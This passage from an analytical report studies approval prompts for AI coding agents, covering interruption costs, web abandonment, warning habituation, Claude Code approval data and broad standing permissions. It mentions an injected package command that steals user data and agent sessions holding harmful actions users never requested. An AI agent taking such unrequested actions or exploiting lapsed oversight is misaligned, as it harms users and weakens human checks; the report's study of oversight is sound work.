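Some interruptions do almost no harm, and people welcome others. One manager in the 2005 study called interruptions about his current project "interactions" because they helped him think, and used "disruptions" only for those that pulled him into a different project. His colleagues also found interruptions most disruptive when they had to switch projects. By that standard, users may welcome an agent's question about the feature they are working on, but not one about another project. This may partly explain why most participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues did not find checkpoints disruptive.

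What people say about related interruptions doesn't quite match the timings, though. In the email experiment, half the interrupted batches came with questions about the participants' own personnel work, and the other half with unrelated questions, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. The topic made no significant difference to speed or stress. A related question may still be worth the interruption for the information it brings, but the evidence that people recover from it more easily is weak.

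The effect of an interruption also depends on how demanding the work is. Bailey and Konstan cite an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved people's decisions when the workload was low and worsened them when it was high. Visible reminders also seem to help people return to their work. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to those covered by other windows, but this may be because people keep their most important work in view.

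Timing is the best-supported condition, since interruptions between tasks caused no measurable delay in Bailey and Konstan's experiment. It's less clear whether users can avoid the delay just by putting off their answer. In the Microsoft logs, people who delayed their response to an alert often finished a paragraph or tidied up their work first, but they took about as long to resume as people who switched immediately. Many of them may have stopped at a convenient moment rather than at the end of a task.

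Delaying the answer also makes the agent wait. In the laboratory, the next natural break was at most half a minute away, but a programmer may not reach one for a long time. If breaks come every 20 minutes and the user answers only then, an agent that asks at a random moment waits ten minutes on average.

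## When people give up: evidence from web pages, payments and queues

Some users never answer the agent. Most research on abandonment comes from web pages, online shops and telephone queues, where a person waits for a system, but at an approval gate the agent usually waits for the person. The web findings therefore apply best to a user who is waiting for someone else's approval or for an automatic review to finish. A user who approves their own agent's actions is more like a shopper who meets an extra security check when paying. The check may take only a few seconds, but the shopper has to act before the purchase can go through.

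### Where the response-time limits come from

Web designers often rely on three limits that the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen popularized in 1993. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds people want to do something else. Dubuc (2018), in *Magic numbers*, traced these limits to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller of IBM. Nielsen had adopted them without testing them, and Dubuc found no experiment in Miller's paper either.

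Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, called his limits "the best calculated guesses by the author" and wanted someone to test them on skilled people doing real work. He does cite laboratory work on how well people can tell short intervals apart, so Dubuc is slightly unfair in saying that no research at all lies behind the limits. But that work shows only that people notice a two-second delay, not that they leave because of one. Miller also made up a statistic as an illustration, and it is easy to misquote. In it, an airline loses 20% of the future reservations of customers who are delayed more than five minutes when booking by phone.

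Miller's reasoning is more useful than his numbers. People divide their work into pieces, and they tolerate a delay much better after finishing a piece than in the middle of one, when they have to keep everything in their heads. Miller therefore set different limits for 17 kinds of response. A reader who turns a page should wait no more than a second. A manager who orders a change to a factory schedule should learn within four seconds that the system has understood the command. The change can then take minutes to take effect, partly because another manager may have to accept it, a step very similar to an approval gate.

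Miller also thought that the harm from waiting grows in steps. Once a person's attention has moved to something else, a ten-second wait may be no better than a five-minute one. He advised that if a response will take more than 15 seconds, the system should let people do other work and collect the answer when it suits them. In *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, Shneiderman (1984) reviewed the experiments done by then and also concluded that waits of more than 15 seconds generally reduce productivity and satisfaction. He found that very fast responses could cause errors too, because people hurried to keep up.

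Later studies of the web did not agree on how long a wait people will tolerate. *A Study on Tolerable Waiting Time* (Nah, 2003) lists proposed limits from one second to 41 seconds. The limits differ partly because the researchers measured different things. One study found that people were no more frustrated after 20 seconds than after one, while another found that performance had already suffered at four seconds.

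### What happened when Google and Bing slowed their pages

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports five experiments in which Google slowed search results for some users and compared those users with a control group to measure the effect of delay.

| Where Google added the delay | Delay | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any processing | 50 ms | 4 weeks | None reported |
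| Before any processing | 100 ms | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| After sending the top of the page | 200 ms | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| After sending the top of the page | 400 ms | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| After sending the first ads | 200 ms | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

Even with the longest delay, people made only about six fewer searches in every thousand, but the effect grew with exposure. Among users whom Google could follow from the start, the 400-millisecond delay reduced searches by 0.44% in the first three weeks and 0.74% in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, the same people still searched 0.21% less than the control group, presumably because they had got used to searching less.

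Bing tried longer delays. Eric Schurman of Bing presented the results alongside Brutlag's at a 2009 conference, and *The Cost of Latency* (Hamilton, 2009) relays the main figures. A two-second delay reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%. According to *The Year of Business Metrics*, another account of the conference, a one-second delay made people take 1.9 seconds longer to click on a result. The speakers' explanation was that people's attention had wandered and took time to return, much as people are slow to get back to work after an interruption.

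Both companies had an interest in persuading their own engineers and other web developers to make pages faster, but controlled experiments are hard to skew, and the reported effects are modest. The main problem in applying the results to agents is that the experiments measured how often people searched, and someone who searches less may just have skipped an unimportant follow-up search. Miller expected slow systems to have this effect, because users who have to wait for each result will settle for an answer after trying fewer alternatives. An agent's user might likewise accept a first draft to avoid the extra approvals a revision would need, and a count of abandoned tasks would miss this because the task would be recorded as finished.

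### Page-speed statistics that are harder to trust

Other figures from the same conference are much larger. At AOL, visitors with the fastest pages viewed about 7.5 pages per visit, while those with the slowest viewed about five. This is only a correlation. People with slow pages also tend to have older computers and worse connections, and may want different things from the site. Viewing more pages could also make the average page faster, because the browser stores parts of the site when it loads the first page and reuses them on later ones.

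The shopping site Shopzilla cut its loading time from about seven seconds to two and reported 25% more page views and 7–12% more revenue. The speedup was part of a year-long redesign, which may have improved more than speed. Google also changed more than speed when it showed some users 30 search results instead of ten. The page took half a second longer to appear, traffic fell by 20%, and a Google executive blamed the delay. At Bing, a half-second delay on its own reduced revenue per user by 1.2%, so most of Google's 20% drop probably came from something else about the longer page.

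The best-known statistics are the least well documented. WPO Stats, a collection of case studies for people who work on web performance, lists a 1% loss of revenue at Amazon for every 100 milliseconds of delay and the research firm Aberdeen Group's figure of a 7% loss of sales for a one-second delay. Each entry is a single sentence that doesn't explain how the figure was measured. If the Amazon figure held for longer delays, an eight-second wait would reduce revenue by 80%. Bing's two-second result works out at about 0.2% per 100 milliseconds, a fifth of the Amazon figure.

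The *Financial Times* delayed every page for some readers. According to WPO Stats, they read 4.9% fewer articles over a week with a one-second delay, 4.4% fewer with two seconds and 7.2% fewer with three. A two-second delay can't really be less harmful than a one-second delay, so differences of half a percentage point are probably noise. After 28 days, the effect of the longer delays had grown, as it had at Google.

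Dubuc points out that collections like this are biased, because companies rarely announce that a faster site made no difference. Even the good experiments test delays of only up to about three seconds. They are a reasonable guide to the effect of an automatic reviewer that adds a second to each action, but not to the effect of waiting 20 minutes for a person's approval.

### Extra approval in payments and medicine

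Online card payments have had something like an approval gate for many years. Under 3-D Secure, the system behind prompts from Visa and Mastercard, the bank that issued the card can ask the shopper to confirm a purchase, for example with a code or in a banking app. European law on strong customer authentication normally requires payers to prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Small payments and those the bank or payment company judges low-risk can be exempt, which amounts to a review threshold.

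Shoppers may not complete this step because they don't have their phone with them, the code doesn't arrive, or they decide they don't want the item enough to continue. Many of the published estimates of lost sales come from companies that sell a remedy. For instance, the payment company Stripe, which sells software that handles these checks for merchants, commissioned a forecast from 451 Research before the European rules took effect in 2019. The forecast put the possible loss at €57 billion in the first year.

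Counting failed payments would also overstate the loss. Some of the people who don't complete the check are thieves with stolen card numbers, whom the check is meant to stop. Others pay with a different card or come back later. To measure the real loss, a merchant has to find out how many honest customers never bought the item. Counting the agent tasks that end at an approval prompt would overstate the loss in the same way, because the user may have stopped a task after seeing that the agent was about to make a mistake.

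American health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before it will pay for a treatment. The patient has to wait and can neither speed up the review nor see how it's going. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of 1,000 physicians, 82% said the process at least sometimes leads patients to abandon treatment.

The 82% is the share of doctors who reported abandonment, not the share of treatments abandoned, and a doctor who sees it a few times a year could give the same answer as one who sees it every week. The association represents doctors and campaigns against prior authorization, while insurers have the opposite interest and argue that reviews prevent unnecessary care. Still, the survey suggests that when approval is slow and out of their hands, people drop even things that matter a great deal to them, and not just tasks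 like a web search, where giving up after five seconds loses them very little.

### A simple model of patience

The simplest way to describe giving up is to assume that people who are still waiting leave at a constant rate, *θ* (theta), however long they have already waited. The chance that someone has left by time *t* is then

1 − e^(−*θt*),

and the average person is willing to wait 1/*θ*.

Nah's experiment provides data for testing this. In a class exercise, 70 students looked up the names of ten software tools by following links on a web page. Seven links worked instantly and three never loaded, so the students had to press "Stop". At the first dead link, the 36 students who had an ordinary blank wait gave up after 13 seconds on average, which makes *θ* 1/13 per second. The model predicts that half of them would leave within 9.0 seconds, and the actual median was 9.

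The model fits less well in detail. A third of these students gave up between five and eight seconds after clicking, but the model predicts 14%. People seem to give a page a few seconds, and then many leave at about the same time, so their rate of leaving isn't really constant.

The students also gave up sooner on later links, waiting four seconds on average at the second dead link and only 3.3 at the third. Nah concludes that web users will tolerate a wait of about two seconds, but bases this on the later links, when the students had good reason to think that a slow page would never arrive. Even at the third link, only 13 of the 36 gave up between two and three seconds, which was the most common interval. The first link is better evidence of how long people wait when they expect an answer, while the later ones show how quickly they learn not to expect one. That should worry anyone whose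 approval requests often sit unanswered until the next day.

The bigger difficulty for agents is that a single rate of giving up can't describe both a person watching a screen and a person who has left a task running. Suppose half of an agent's users are watching and will wait two minutes on average for someone else's approval, while the other half are doing something else and will wait eight hours on average. If approval takes ten minutes, 99% of the watchers will have given up by then but only 2% of the others, or about 51% overall. An analyst who knew only the overall figure and assumed a single rate would conclude that the average user waits 14 minutes. The table compares that analyst's predictions with what would happen.

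| Time until approval | Watching users who give up | Users doing something else who give up | All users who give up | Prediction from a single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 39% | 0.2% | 20% | 7% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 2% | 51% | 51% |
| 60 minutes | Almost 100% | 12% | 56% | 99% |

The single rate is badly wrong in both directions. A company that relied on it would expect to save almost half of its tasks by cutting approval time from an hour to ten minutes, but would actually save about one in twenty. Most of the gain comes from getting below ten minutes, because the impatient users have all left by then. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but in any mixed group the impatient people leave first, so those who remain look increasingly patient.

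A user's group isn't fixed, either. Someone who knows in advance that approval will take an hour can start the task before lunch and never become a watcher. This is the same idea as Miller's advice about 15 seconds, and it suggests that telling people how long approval will take may matter as much as making it faster.

### Giving up in a queue

Telephone call centers have studied impatience most carefully, because callers who hang up are easy to count. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002), in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers*, point out that the standard staffing models assumed callers would wait as long as it took. They analyze the simplest alternative, in which patience follows the constant-rate model. The queueing formula used earlier for a busy reviewer also assumes that nobody leaves.

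With constant-rate patience, there is a simple relationship between waiting and giving up. Suppose λ (lambda) requests arrive per minute and each waits *W* minutes on average, including those whose users give up. At any moment there are then λ*W* requests waiting. Their users give up at rate *θ* each, so *θ*λ*W* requests are lost per minute. As a share of all the requests that arrive, that is

*θ* × *W*.

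If people are willing to wait 50 minutes on average and the average wait is five, 10% of requests are lost.

Each person who gives up also makes the queue shorter for everyone else. A compliance team could therefore see its waiting times fall because employees had given up, and take this as a sign that it had enough staff.

Patience is also easy to underestimate if we average only the waits of users who gave up. Suppose users dropped 100 of 1,000 requests, after waiting six minutes on average. Users were willing to wait at least as long as they did for the other 900, and nobody knows how much longer they would have stayed. Under the constant-rate model, the right estimate of *θ* is the number of requests dropped divided by the total time users spent waiting on all requests. If they waited 5,000 minutes in total, *θ* is 0.02 per minute, and the average user would wait 50 minutes before giving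 up, not six. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) uses a full year of records of every call to a small bank, and analyzes patience separately from arrivals and call lengths. An organization with good logs of its approval requests could do the same.

### Progress bars and visible effort

The other 34 students in Nah's experiment saw a bar that moved back and forth while they waited. The bar didn't show progress, and nothing was loading because the links were dead. Even so, they waited an average of 38 seconds at the first dead link, almost three times as long as the students without a bar.

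In *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), some participants in a simulated travel search saw which sites the system was searching while they waited, and others saw only a progress bar. The first group valued the service more. People sometimes even preferred a site that showed its work and made them wait over one that returned identical results instantly. But showing the work backfired when the results were bad, as on a simulated dating site that returned a poor match. The experiments measured what people thought of the service and which one they would choose, with waits of about a minute at most, so they provide little evidence about who would give up after an hour.

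While an agent is working, it can list the files it reads and the tests it runs, which may well make users more patient. At an approval gate, it has no ongoing work to list. A moving bar beside "waiting for approval" would be like the bar in Nah's experiment, which kept students looking at a page that was never going to load. The bar reduced giving up, but each student spent about 25 more seconds at that link. Keeping users at the screen doesn't benefit them if they could have been doing something else.

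Honest information about the wait should help more. Nah cites a study by Hui and Zhou in which customers who were told how long they would have to wait felt more in control and were therefore more willing to wait, though the wait didn't feel shorter. An approval gate might show who has the request, whether they have opened it and how long they usually take. Even without a guaranteed time, "usually within two hours" is enough for a user to decide whether to stay.

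### How much delay agent users accept

If users of agents were as impatient as Nah's students were when they met their first blank page, only about one in 10,000 would wait two minutes. Deployed agents routinely take longer. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production*, 66% of deployed systems allowed response times of minutes or more, and 17% had no explicit limit.

The main reason seems to be what people compare the wait with. A searcher compares a slow page with the fast one they got yesterday, while an employee compares the agent with doing the job by hand. Teams told the researchers that agents that took minutes were still ten times faster than people. One agent prepares insurance approval requests that clinicians would otherwise have to prepare themselves. A few more minutes make no difference there, especially since the insurer will take far longer to reply.

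These answers came from the people who build agents, and users might have been less tolerant of the delays. The survey covered only systems in production or pilot use, so it may have missed agents that were abandoned earlier because they were too slow. Just over half of the systems mainly served a company's own employees, who can't switch to a competitor as easily as a web searcher can. If they dislike the waiting, they are more likely to use the agent less or turn off the approval gate.

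Voice agents are the clearest exception, and delay is the main problem in deploying them. Miller observed in 1968 that silences of more than four seconds in a conversation become embarrassing because they suggest the connection has broken. If a voice agent needs a supervisor's approval for a refund, it will probably have to tell the caller that someone is checking, and the caller may be better off getting a call back later.

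Even patient users may give up if a task has many gates. If each gate causes 2% of users to drop the task, ten gates lose 18% of them:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The chance that a user gives up could rise from gate to gate, as it did for Nah's students when one link after another failed to load, or it could fall. Miller expected people to wait longer for a result if they had put more time into the request, and a user whose agent has nearly finished a job has a good reason to answer one more prompt. But dropping a task at the last gate is the worst outcome for the user, because all the earlier waiting and reading is wasted.

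To measure abandonment in an agent's logs, researchers have to decide how long a user must be silent to count as having given up, since even the 31-day gap in the coding traces ended with the user's return. A one-hour cutoff would include people who were only at lunch, while waiting a month would delay the results so long that the product might have changed. Checking whether the user later restarted the task or did it by hand would help, because someone who finished the job without the agent has lost much less than someone who never finished it.

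## Repeated permission prompts and fading attention

Most users answer approval prompts, but after enough harmless requests, many become habituated and approve without reading.

Repeated permission prompts encourage people to approve commands without reading them. Suppose one command in a thousand would do damage, as in the earlier example, and a developer answers 50 requests a day. On average, a harmful command comes up once every 20 working days, by which time the developer has approved about a thousand harmless ones. Reading those harmless commands first only delayed their approval. A better agent can make this worse, because its harmful requests are even rarer. Mitchell and colleagues connect the problem with the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to step in as the system does more by itself.

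Users who stop reading permission requests save little time. In the earlier estimate for someone busy with other work, a request took 65 seconds, of which reading and deciding took only eight. If habituation cuts those eight seconds to two, the request still takes 59 seconds, and the check may no longer catch anything.

### How quickly attention fades

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports a study that used functional MRI to measure brain activity as people viewed repeated warnings. Activity in the visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The usual explanation is that the brain stores a model of the warning at first sight and responds less to later ones that match it. This happens automatically, so telling users to concentrate probably won't prevent it.

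In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 15 people over five consecutive days. Each day, participants lay in a scanner and looked at 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point. The average fell from 9.1 per picture on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 fixations each time a warning was repeated, or about 0.75 by the fourth showing. Overnight it recovered by 0.37, about half of that loss.

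The participants weren't necessarily wrong to look less at familiar warnings, because the text of each one never changed and they only had to rate how serious it was. Paying less attention to approval prompts is riskier because the prompts look alike but contain different commands. Two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarize, are closer to this situation. In the first, people clicked through a rapid series of dialogs before the message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing a dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

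Attention can fade even when people see only a few prompts a day. Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their phones, who saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. By the end, participants heeded the warnings substantially less.

Some of the phone users got warnings that looked different each time, and their caution declined much more slowly. In the scanner, changes such as a red background or a jiggling window had also kept people looking. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's summary of the research, reports that slight changes made people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time". These results are evidence that sameness is part of the problem, but varying the prompts is less clearly a remedy for coding agents, since a developer who gets 50 jiggling prompts a day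 may turn them off.

### Habits from other dialogs

People may already have the habit of accepting prompts without reading them when they first open an agent. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) describe a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent dialog. The more a version resembled a software license agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Polite wording, and buttons that made it clear the choice was voluntary, reduced consent. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people had learned to accept anything that looks like a license agreement because they usually have to accept one before they can use a program.

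Android used to list an app's permissions on a page just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers then watched 24 other people install an app. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed.

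Habituation explains only part of this. Three of the ten people who skipped the list volunteered that they used to read it. One participant had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location, because so many did. But another ten people had never noticed the list, so their attention could not have faded. Two of them mistook the page for legal terms.

Reading the list wouldn't have been enough. Of 302 people who answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed, eight got all three right. Similarly, a developer may read every word of an unfamiliar shell command and still not understand what it does. Felt, Ha and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that carry no clear risk, because people who see warnings about harmless things come to think all warnings are unimportant.

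Microsoft had a similar problem with User Account Control, a Windows Vista feature that asks for approval before a program changes the system. *User Account Control* (Fathi, 2008) reports that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. The share of sessions with at least one prompt had fallen from 50% to 33%, so fewer prompts didn't lead people to refuse a larger share of them. Perhaps people were still approving out of habit, or perhaps the remaining prompts were just as legitimate, since Windows itself caused about 40% of them.

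Microsoft's laboratory tests are better evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen a Vista dialog, and some didn't remember seeing one at all. In tests of new designs that showed, for example, where a file had come from, 83% could explain the dialog. The old dialogs had evidently failed because they were hard to understand as well as frequent.

Before releasing Windows 7, Microsoft also compared two settings on a test version. Half the users got a prompt for every system change, and the other half got one only when a program tried to make a change. *Update on UAC* (DeVaan, 2009) reports that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. Users saw more than two in about 15% of sessions with the stricter setting and 4% with the other, yet malware infections were about equally common in both groups.

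The extra prompts may have failed to help for some reason other than inattention. DeVaan points out that clever malware avoids the actions that trigger a prompt, and against such malware even an alert user would have had nothing to refuse. DeVaan also doesn't give the number of infections, and if there were only a few, the comparison could have missed a real benefit.

### Browser warnings that people heed

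People don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to 25.4 million security warnings during ordinary browsing. The table shows how often they clicked through a warning to reach the page.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
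| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning are almost always right. Warnings about a site's identity are often false alarms, set off because someone has set up a harmless site badly, and people clicked through them far more often. We would expect this if people learn from false alarms to ignore a warning, though the warnings also differ in how frightening they look and sound.

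Differences within Chrome's identity warning suggest the same thing. The most common problem, a security certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also clicked through the more common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt consider this a sign of warning fatigue, but they mention another possible explanation, which is that an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that worked last week, while a site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit.

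Some of the gap between the browsers came from the design of the warning. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to different versions of the identity warning and measured 130,754 responses. A near-copy of Firefox's warning reduced click-through from 67.9% to 56.1%. The reduction lasted all ten days of the experiment, even among people who saw the warning repeatedly, though ten days may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

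The researchers ruled out several explanations for the improvement. Removing Firefox's picture of a human figure or restyling the warning in Google's colors made no difference. The copy required two clicks to proceed, but 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. The remaining possible explanations are the wording, the layout and the default button. This suggests that adding a second "Are you sure?" to an approval gate mostly adds friction, while a clearer description of the action could change some decisions.

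### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argues that a rate this high means many users are approving by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which makes the 97% hard to interpret.

If one command in a thousand is harmful, the approval rates of a reviewer who catches every harmful command and one who catches none will differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. A 97% approval rate would mean 30 refusals for every harmful command. Most of those refusals must have reasons other than danger, such as a pointless step, and users can hardly object to pointless steps without reading at least some of the prompts.

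Repeating a request that someone has already approved also raises the approval rate. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one site after a warning but clicks through the warning on nine visits to another. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so the click-through rate would be 90%. Firefox remembered the decision by default, so the rate would be 50%. Similarly, a developer who approves the same test command 32 times and refuses one deletion has an approval rate of 97%, though they made two different decisions and may have thought carefully about both.

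The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no. Anthropic sees it as evidence that they examine plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible because plans are rarer and come up before the work starts. But a plan also contains more to object to. If users disliked 3% of individual steps, and a plan had 16 independent steps, they would find something wrong with

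1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

of plans, with no difference in attention. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a revision.

Response times are only slightly easier to interpret. In Chrome, 47% of the people who clicked through an identity warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. This suggests that those who clicked through gave the warning less thought, but a developer can recognize a familiar command in a second and be right to approve it. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed deliberately examined some requests more closely than others.

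The clearest way to find out whether people are reading permission prompts is to show them one they should refuse and see whether they refuse it.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic did this in its study of 1,053 paid testers, described earlier. Approving the dangerous command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

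The share who refused the command was 13.6% overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the earlier figure of $10 of expected damage per request, a gate that catches 17% is worth $1.70 per request, and one that catches 5% is worth 50 cents. If answering takes 65 seconds at first and 59 seconds once the developer has stopped reading, the cost falls only from $1.08 to 98 cents, at the earlier rate of a dollar per minute of the developer's time. On these numbers, the gate is worth having early in the session but not after 50 or more prompts.

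Repetition within the session can't be the main reason the testers missed the command, because about 83% of them approved it even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts to the session, as Böhme and Köpsell's work would suggest, or not understood the command. They may also have seen no reason to care, since the project wasn't theirs.

This last possibility is the study's biggest weakness. In a laboratory study of browser warnings that Akhawe and Felt discuss, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those logging in to their own accounts did.

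The browser studies also suggest roughly how large the error could be. In two laboratory studies, between 20% and 45% of people heeded a Firefox identity warning on a bank or library site. In the field, people heeded 67% of the warnings, although Firefox had changed the wording by then. If developers working on their own projects outperformed the testers by the same factor, they would catch between 20% and 46% of dangerous commands. This is a guess by analogy. At those rates, the gate would be worth $2.00 to $4.60 per request instead of $1.36, but people would still catch far fewer dangerous commands than Anthropic's automatic review, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

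Other features of the study may have made the testers look better than real users. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be careful, and each tester was certain to meet a dangerous command, while a real user may go weeks without one. The command was also obviously dangerous. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, gives an example where the danger is not obvious. The instructions for a software package require the agent to download some model files before it runs the tests, and the download program also steals the user's data. A developer could read that command with full attention and still approve it.

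The fall from 17% to 5% fits the warning research, but its size is uncertain. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of testers who saw the command late in a session. If the refusal rate was never above 17% in between, that number can't have been more than about 300, of whom about 15 refused. With a group that large, chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But if only 60 testers saw the command late and three refused, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The announcement also doesn't specify whether the command appeared at random points. If it didn't, the people who saw it after 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

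Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and its automatic reviewer is designed to block clearly dangerous commands. Willison fully accepted the point about confirmation fatigue but wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that automatic review stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% under automatic review. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in general.

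Anthropic concludes that a model should review most commands. Mitchell and colleagues accept that "approval fatigue" is real but argue that developers should instead design agents around what a reviewer needs in order to pay attention, and that employers should rotate reviewers and train them to recognize when they are tired. They also warn of a feedback loop if companies train models on people's responses. An approval someone gave without reading could then teach the next version of the agent that the action was acceptable.

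## Workarounds: bypass modes and broad standing permissions

Users who no longer think permission prompts are worth answering can keep clicking "yes", or they can stop the prompts from appearing. Coding agents offer the second choice, often in the prompt itself. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code requests permission to run a project's tests, and the user has four options: approve, approve and not be asked again for this kind of command, approve and switch to automatic review, or refuse.

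Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing permission, a saved rule that lets matching actions run without a prompt. For shell commands, the rule normally applies to all later sessions in the same project. A rule for the project's test command removes one familiar prompt, but a broader rule for Python removes most of the approval check because it lets the agent run any Python program it can write.

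Bypass mode skips all the prompts. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage. Rules that forbid particular actions still apply, so a user can turn off the prompts and still block specific commands.

At 50 requests a day and 65 seconds each, the earlier estimate for someone busy with other work, prompts take 54 minutes a day. A standing permission is attractive because it takes one click and gives the user that time back immediately, while any harm it causes may come months later or never.

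### How many users avoid the gate

In June 2026, two months before automatic review became the default, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands, according to Anthropic. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python, which allow nearly as much.

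It's unclear whether those two shares refer to all active users or only to those who wrote a rule. If they refer to all active users, about 97% of the people who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to people who wrote a rule, about half of them wrote a very broad one, which is 24% of all active users.

An outside count gives some support to the lower figure. UpGuard (2026), a security company, analyzed 18,470 Claude Code settings files in public code repositories. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any program run with Node.js (a tool for running JavaScript), and 2.6% allowed a new shell in which any command would run. At most 31.5% of the files, then, contained at least one of these rules. But UpGuard counted files, which usually belong to a single project, while Anthropic's figure includes anyone with a broad rule in even one project.

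UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking, and only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. Developers usually keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most. They also may not have thought of the rules themselves. UpGuard points out that Claude Code proposes a rule when a user keeps approving similar commands, and that the proposed rule can allow a command with any arguments.

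Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it groups developers who permanently approved one test command with those who switched off every prompt. The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode are easier to interpret, because those users had turned off prompts before the agent asked for anything. That figure counts sessions, so heavy users of Claude Code have more influence on it.

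Users seem to become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users may learn to trust the agent, or they may get tired of the prompts. Users who kept the prompts on may also have been more likely to stop using the product before reaching 750 sessions.

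The June figures now matter less for many users. Under automatic review, Claude Code ignores standing permissions that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, but they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

### Trust and deadlines

Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about when they relax their oversight. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. Many relaxed their oversight because of trust, with 57.0% more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted and 31.8% watching an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

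Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of what the agent wrote, and shipped it after a test worked. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

Users may grant a standing permission because an agent has a good record or because they face a deadline. A good record is evidence that the agent's next action is less likely to do harm, whereas a deadline makes requests more burdensome to answer without changing the danger. A settings file doesn't show which reason led to the permission, and a rule that someone accepted in a hurry on Friday still applies on Monday, when there is time to read. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

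Not everyone wants fewer prompts. In the survey, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission, and in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who could set standing rules often chose to be asked for approval.

The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of themselves. Many came through the researchers' contacts or online groups about AI agents, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The answers are probably a more reliable guide to why people relax their oversight than to how often they do.

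### The compliance budget

Security researchers studied workarounds in offices long before developers had AI agents. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on what they expected to gain or lose personally. The compliance budget is the amount of effort a person will put into security before they start to avoid it.

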